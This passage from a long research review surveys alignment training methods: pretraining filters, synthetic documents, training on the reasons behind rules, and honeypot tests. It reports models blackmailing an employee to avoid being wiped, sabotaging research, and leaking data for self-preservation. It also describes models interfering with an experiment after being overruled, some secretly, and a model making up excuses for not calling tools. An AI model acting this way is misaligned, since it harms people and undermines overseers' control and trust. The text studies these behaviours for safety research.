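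This is a high standard compared with earlier safeguards, but not compared with what a determined attacker could do. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to obtain than the computing power, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The researchers do not know how much data a real attacker would need. Their models were small and not trained as assistants, and multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model could help somebody in a laboratory.

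Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

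### Why knowledge and dispositions may need different treatment

O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text in general. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with several bad examples could still make them misbehave. To explain the contrast, the researchers propose that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes.

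Suppose a filter catches 98% of the pages it targets. If 300 pages on the web describe a certain laboratory technique, six will remain, and they may leave out essential steps. If ten million pages show somebody lying to keep power, 200,000 will remain, enough for a model to learn from. Most of those pages are about people, so a filter for text about AI would not remove them. A model also needs some idea of deception to avoid it, just as a person who has never heard of fraud would struggle to refuse to take part in it. Geodesic's aligned documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

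Adding text, unlike filtering, works better for teaching a disposition than for suppressing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce their filter by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with false information and mixing the rewritten versions into midtraining. This brought no convincing benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the documents still taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess well. Claude had also rewritten each document separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn. Teaching a disposition doesn't require such precision, because thousands of documents can differ in every detail and still all show an AI reporting the security flaw.

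The two also differ in how easily later training can reverse them. Filling a gap in knowledge requires supplying the missing facts, while changing a disposition may only require showing the model which of its existing tendencies to follow. In the trading experiment, 164 examples did that.

This account fits the evidence, but no experiment has tested it directly. The studies used different filters, documents and tests, and Geodesic's filter did reduce misaligned choices before post-training. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to one piece of knowledge and one disposition in the same model, then measure how much further training it takes to reverse each.

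Some behaviour depends on both inclination and knowledge. For example, a model inclined to hide its intentions also needs to know how its developers monitor its reasoning, and filtering can remove such specific, technical knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that developers combine three measures: add documents about good behaviour, put accounts of bad behaviour in context, and filter out only the most harmful details, possibly including detailed descriptions of monitoring methods.

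## Teaching a model the reasons for its rules

Most of Geodesic's documents showed an AI doing the right thing in one situation. Anthropic has also trained its Claude models on text that explains why an action is right, hoping the models will apply the explanation to situations that no training text describes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of this work.

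### Blackmail and a gap in the training data

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several developers in invented dilemmas. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Other dilemmas tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such tests honeypots because they give the model an opportunity to misbehave.

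Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded the wrong thing, its training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or its safety training might have left a gap. They now think the third explanation is mostly right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was RLHF on ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way a science fiction writer would.

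Two results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour was tied to the character called Claude. When Anthropic ran a small version of its usual safety training on another model, misconduct fell only slightly and soon levelled off. Neither result rules out other causes, since Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

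Google DeepMind traced the same fault in its own model mainly to a different source, the examples used in fine-tuning. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, with responses from different teacher models. The trained model blackmailed people when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly did not when they were the ones the developers of Olmo 3 had used for the same prompts. Much of the difference came from about 540 prompts that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to those prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The two accounts may be more similar than they seem, because in both the model blackmails people when it treats the situation as a story with a part to play.

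### The same good behaviour, with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations much like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competitor's work. They then used an AI judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't take the unethical option. Training on them barely helped. Selecting transcripts by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because those scores were a poor measure of good conduct in such situations.

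The team then changed how the model wrote its responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt. It told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so the new model saw only the responses. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on each dataset, averaged over the honeypots for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

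| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In a published transcript written without the instruction, an AI that assesses damaged ships considers sabotaging a rival system and says in a couple of sentences that it won't. In a transcript written with it, an AI whose employer judges it by an unfair measure refuses to falsify the data. It goes through its duties one by one, then plans to document the problem and raise it through the proper channels.

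Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Since every transcript in both datasets shows good behaviour, the actions alone can't explain why one dataset worked so much better. But the instruction also called for openness and deference to people, so the responses may have contained better alternatives to misconduct as well as better arguments against it. A stricter test would keep the actions the same and delete the explanations, or replace them with equally long explanations unrelated to ethics.

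The team also trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to be ruthless. This lowered misconduct further, presumably because the model learned to behave well even when prompted to do otherwise.

### Advising people who face a dilemma

In the most efficient dataset in the table, the users face the dilemmas, rather than the AI. They describe a reasonable goal they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the assistant advises them. In one example, a security architect for a power grid must get human approval before any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers have begun to exploit the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to name a number because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It asks why an automated response once cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests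 that quick, easily reversed measures could run automatically while riskier ones still wait for approval.

The team produced this "difficult advice" in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave and why, into short sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem where a fair amount is at stake.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
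4. Have Claude review the message and improve it, for example by making it sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a response with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to match that section as closely as possible.

Kutasov and colleagues left out some steps to find out which ones mattered. Without step 4, misconduct was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, so training on three million tokens of unrevised advice was hardly better than no training.

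The 19% makes it less clear why reasons work. The unrevised advice also came from a model with an encouraging system prompt, and for the dilemmas in the table, such a prompt reduced misconduct to 3% without any rewriting. Perhaps rough explanations are enough when the training examples closely resemble the test, but a model needs careful ones to generalize to a very different setting. This is a guess, because the team compared the number of transcripts and tokens but not the quality of the reasoning.

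Training on the advice matched the results of training on the largest set of dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did better on a broader automated assessment, in which AI auditors look for many kinds of misconduct. Training on the dilemmas had not improved the results of that assessment. This difference mattered to Anthropic in practice because it had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic did not train on those dilemmas.

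### Documents about the constitution, and stories

If explanations in conversations help, a developer could also teach the constitution directly. Constitutional AI used written principles to guide a judge, whereas this method trains the model on text about the principles. The team generated about a hundred types of document, such as podcast transcripts and academic papers, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. Claude then wrote documents of each subtype, reviewed and rewrote them, and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Some documents criticise the constitution, as real discussion of it would.

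The most useful documents either imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on their country's constitution. Models trained on the documents remembered the content better and invented less than models trained on the same content as questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model learns most of its facts from documents during pretraining, whereas training on chats about unfamiliar facts may teach it that an assistant makes things up.

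They mixed in about 12,000 short stories, 30 million tokens in total, in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes what it thinks and feels. Many are just difficult conversations in which the AI sets boundaries or stays calm under criticism. Adding the stories to the documents cut misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The team doesn't know whether the stories' attention to mental health matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work as well.

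Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. This result isn't comparable to the 1% achieved with advice, because the documents were used to train a base model that afterwards received only a little general chat training, while the advice was used to train a finished assistant that had a much lower rate to begin with.

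A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. Among the team's experimental models, those that remembered more of it also blackmailed less, so some of the content affected behaviour. But the models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. This suggests that a model can know a great deal about the character called Claude without fully adopting that character as its own.

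### Unused tools and later reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues blamed the lack of tool use in safety training, and one experiment tested this explanation fairly directly. In Anthropic's existing reinforcement learning tasks, a user typically makes a harmful request in a plain chat. The team kept the requests but added longer, more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools the model could call, none of which were useful for the request. When these tasks were mixed with the originals, behaviour in the honeypots improved slightly but significantly faster. Since the tools and the system prompts changed together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

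A bigger question is whether gains from training on documents last through reinforcement learning, since most of a modern model's post-training rewards something other than good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those were then trained on carefully written conversations about harmful requests or about Claude's values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning, and the versions that behaved better before it still behaved better afterwards.

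But this reinforcement learning used only tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which are the least likely to undo it. Coding and mathematics tasks are more likely to weaken a model's principles, because it can often score higher by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it. OpenAI did use rewards for coding and mathematics when it retested Geodesic's documents, and it found no reliable benefit for agents, although those documents gave the model less explanation. Anthropic's released models go through all of its training and still do well on the honeypots, which is encouraging. But they also had many other improvements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the documents contributed.

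### Identical examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller study that isolates what documents add to examples. It starts from the problem that examples rarely determine which lesson to draw from them. For instance, an assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie might value cheap, easy-to-find things, favour American products, or just like cream cheese.

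The researchers wrote two model specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents discussing one of the specs, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec then preferred the more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the model trained on the loyalty spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the conversations.

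This is strong evidence that an explanation can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but examples that contradict the explanation may outweigh it. In Baines and colleagues' trading experiment, which had a similar design, replacing 2% of the examples was enough to override the documents.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to a version of the blackmail problem, in which a company's email agent learns it may be replaced and could leak data or put an employee in danger to stop it. They wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down distorts judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were ordinary single-turn conversations that followed the spec. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted harmfully.

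| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The second row follows the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, an existing method that trains a model on written reasoning about its rules. Training on documents and then on examples without such reasoning also beat the second row on both models. Developers may want to avoid training the reasoning directly, because a model trained to produce the right reasoning could become harder to monitor.

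Adding the documents also let the researchers match the results of training on examples alone with only a tenth to a sixtieth as many examples, depending on the model and the type of example. Those figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents, but a model can write those without anyone judging each one. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples containing written reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped.

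The test's setting differed greatly from the training conversations, so the result shows that principles learned from text and simple chat can carry over to an agent with tools. But the researchers wrote their spec about self-preservation, and the test measures whether a model will do harm to preserve itself. The result therefore leaves open whether a spec about one subject would improve behaviour on another.

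### Explaining a rule or adding detail

Developers disagree about whether a spec should mostly explain or mostly prescribe. Explanations might help a model handle cases that no rule covers, while detailed rules make it harder to interpret the spec in whatever way is convenient. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split the rules into enough subrules to match the second's length. The model for each spec received the same amount of training text.

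Both longer specs reduced misconduct. They differed more in how often a model misinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and zero. Explanations therefore seem especially useful for preventing this kind of misreading, though the Qwen3 figures are too low to add much evidence. Adding either subrules or explanations would improve a short list of unexplained rules.

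### The test on Gemini 3 Flash

These results come from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and Kutasov helped to supervise Li and colleagues' study. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind has since tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash, with some advice from Li. The team wrote a list of good traits for the model and had Gemini 3.1 Pro use it to generate two kinds of training data. The first was documents, such as Reddit threads and research papers, set in a world where Gemini has these traits. The second was conversations in which the assistant shows these traits while advising on difficult problems.

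The team chose four tests unlike this training data. In the first, another model plays a therapy client with delusions and tries to get Gemini to confirm them. The second puts an agent under pressure to break rules to perform well. The third is a version of Anthropic's honeypots. In the fourth, an AI auditor spends five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait.

The chat data improved results on all four tests, with mild to significant gains. The documents improved results on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chat data. The final models' general abilities hardly changed. The chat results, from another company and a different model, support the finding that training a model on advice to users can improve its behaviour as an agent. The evidence for the documents is weaker, because the team spent weeks getting no benefit from them and early versions badly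 damaged the model's abilities.

Documents taught the model to name the traits much better than conversations did. But the early versions could list good principles without acting on them, so a developer who tested only the model's descriptions of its values would have concluded too soon that the training had worked.

The experiment didn't compare explained traits with unexplained ones, so it can't confirm that reasons matter more than demonstrations. The traits document that worked best included explanations of how to weigh one trait against another and when not to follow one. The team thinks these explanations helped, but it changed several other things at the same time.

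Training can also damage a model in ways that look like good behavior. Because the synthetic conversations contained no tool use, some early models became worse at calling tools and occasionally made up an excuse for not calling them, which a grader might count as a principled refusal. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data reduced the problem, as did starting the document training from a model that had not yet learned to chat.

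### How much a perfect score means

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. The score is weak evidence for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic trained that model, like Sonnet 4.5 before it, on imitations of the test. Anthropic was more cautious in a passage of its Haiku 4.5 report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. It declined to publish the full results because the model often said that it was being tested, and wrote of the model's behaviour in these scenarios, "We do not trust it to be representative."

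Later models were not trained on those imitations, but they may still recognise the test. Anthropic published its scenarios in 2025, so newer models' pretraining data could include descriptions of them. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about a 2026 model, notes that Opus 4.8 mentions being tested more often than other recent Claude models. One automated audit suggested the opposite, though Anthropic believes that audit is wrong.

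The controlled experiments are safer in this respect because Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. But a model just trained on thousands of ethical dilemmas may be more likely to treat a new one as a test, in which case its score would improve more than its behavior in real use. OpenAI raised a similar concern about Geodesic's documents.

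Another weakness is that Kutasov and colleagues judged the many versions of their datasets largely by the same three honeypots. They describe trying these versions as one of the most important parts of the work. Even if none of the honeypot scenarios appears in the training data, the best of many datasets will look somewhat better on them than it really is. The broader automated assessment is a partial check, but Anthropic designed that too. An outside group with its own scenarios and access to the models from each experiment could measure how much of the improvement remains.

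New scenarios have already revealed faults that the old ones missed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave several models the role of research agent on a fictional project that was about to remove another model's ability to report on its own states. In the scenario, the agent had objected and the project leader had overruled it. The table shows in how many of its 20 runs each model interfered without permission.

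| Model | Interfered and told the team | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers. They developed the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with 20 runs the true rate for Opus 4.5 could be from about 22% to 61%. Still, a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test readily blocked its employer's experiment on ethical grounds.

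The Claude models at least told people what they had done, which is much better than secret sabotage and consistent with their constitution's ban on deceiving people. But a model that can extend ethical reasons to new cases may also reach conclusions that its developers reject. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is its first model to criticise a rule in the constitution, the one requiring it to obey certain absolute limits even when it considers them unethical. A model can criticise a rule and still obey it, and neither finding shows that training on reasons was the cause. Anthropic could test this by running the new scenario on its experimental models trained with and without the advice data.

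### Paying people to write the reasons

Claude and Gemini wrote nearly all the training text in these experiments. In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, a short post on the forum LessWrong from November 2026, testingthewaters argues that people should write it instead. The post proposes hiring scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they would reason through a set of hard questions. They would also hold long conversations in which someone with a particular ethical position plays the assistant. The post suggests collecting at least 2 gigabytes of text and paying the writers fairly so that they do their best work.

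It criticises documents written by language models for being less diverse than real text and having a recognisable style. The developers' experience supports this. Kutasov and colleagues had to forbid Claude to use names such as Chen and Sarah because they kept appearing. Google DeepMind's early documents often had a character who criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right.

Patterns across training examples can affect behaviour too. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team now uses a language model to find recurring patterns in batches of data and count how common each one is. When the team removed conversations that opened by validating the user's feelings, the share of the trained model's responses that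 opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The model's tendency to confirm delusions did not change, so not every pattern is harmful.

Model-written data can also pass on faults that nobody can find in the text. In Google DeepMind's filtering experiment, the student model picked up its teacher's inclination to blackmail from responses that had nothing to do with blackmail, and deleting suspicious examples hardly helped. This is a stronger reason than style to use human writers. As a cheaper precaution, Kutasov and colleagues had Sonnet 4 write the drafts instead of the larger Opus 4, which was more prone to misconduct.

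No experiment here directly compared a model trained on human-written moral reasoning with one trained on model-written reasoning about the same questions. Model-written advice reduced misconduct from 22% to 1%, so human writers could hardly do better on these tests. Any advantage of human writing would have to show up elsewhere, such as in unfamiliar situations or in conversations with people whose moral views differ from Anthropic's. The closest human example, Sencar and colleagues' demonstrations based on Islamic ethics, had no model-written version to compare with.

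Cost depends mainly on the size of the dataset. Two gigabytes of English is roughly 330 million words. If a scholar writes 500 words an hour for $50, which is probably too little pay for a specialist, the whole collection would take about 670,000 hours and cost $33 million. But the advice dataset had only 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words. At the same rates, that much writing would cost about $225,000, less than half the price Lambert gives for a smaller preference-data contract. The proposed collection may therefore be far larger than necessary.

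Scholars from different traditions will often recommend different actions, whereas Anthropic rewrote each response to agree with one constitution. If the model trains on all the scholars' answers without knowing who wrote them, it may learn to pick a position more or less at random or to favor the most common one. A developer could label each answer with its tradition, or ask every writer to explain the strongest opposing view before giving their own. Someone would still have to decide how the assistant should act when the traditions conflict. The developer would also need to make sure that people wrote the text, since some of OpenAI's contractors used chatbots on tasks where this was forbidden.

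Scholars might provide much of the benefit by rewriting a model's drafts instead of writing answers from scratch. The final rewrite made nearly all the difference in Anthropic's pipeline, and Google DeepMind recommends saving the most expensive models for that stage. To test this, a developer could take a few thousand of the same user dilemmas and prepare three sets of answers: one written by a model, one written by people, and one drafted by a model and rewritten by people. The developer could then train a copy of the same starting model on each set and have an outside group test the copies on new scenarios, which would show what the human work adds.
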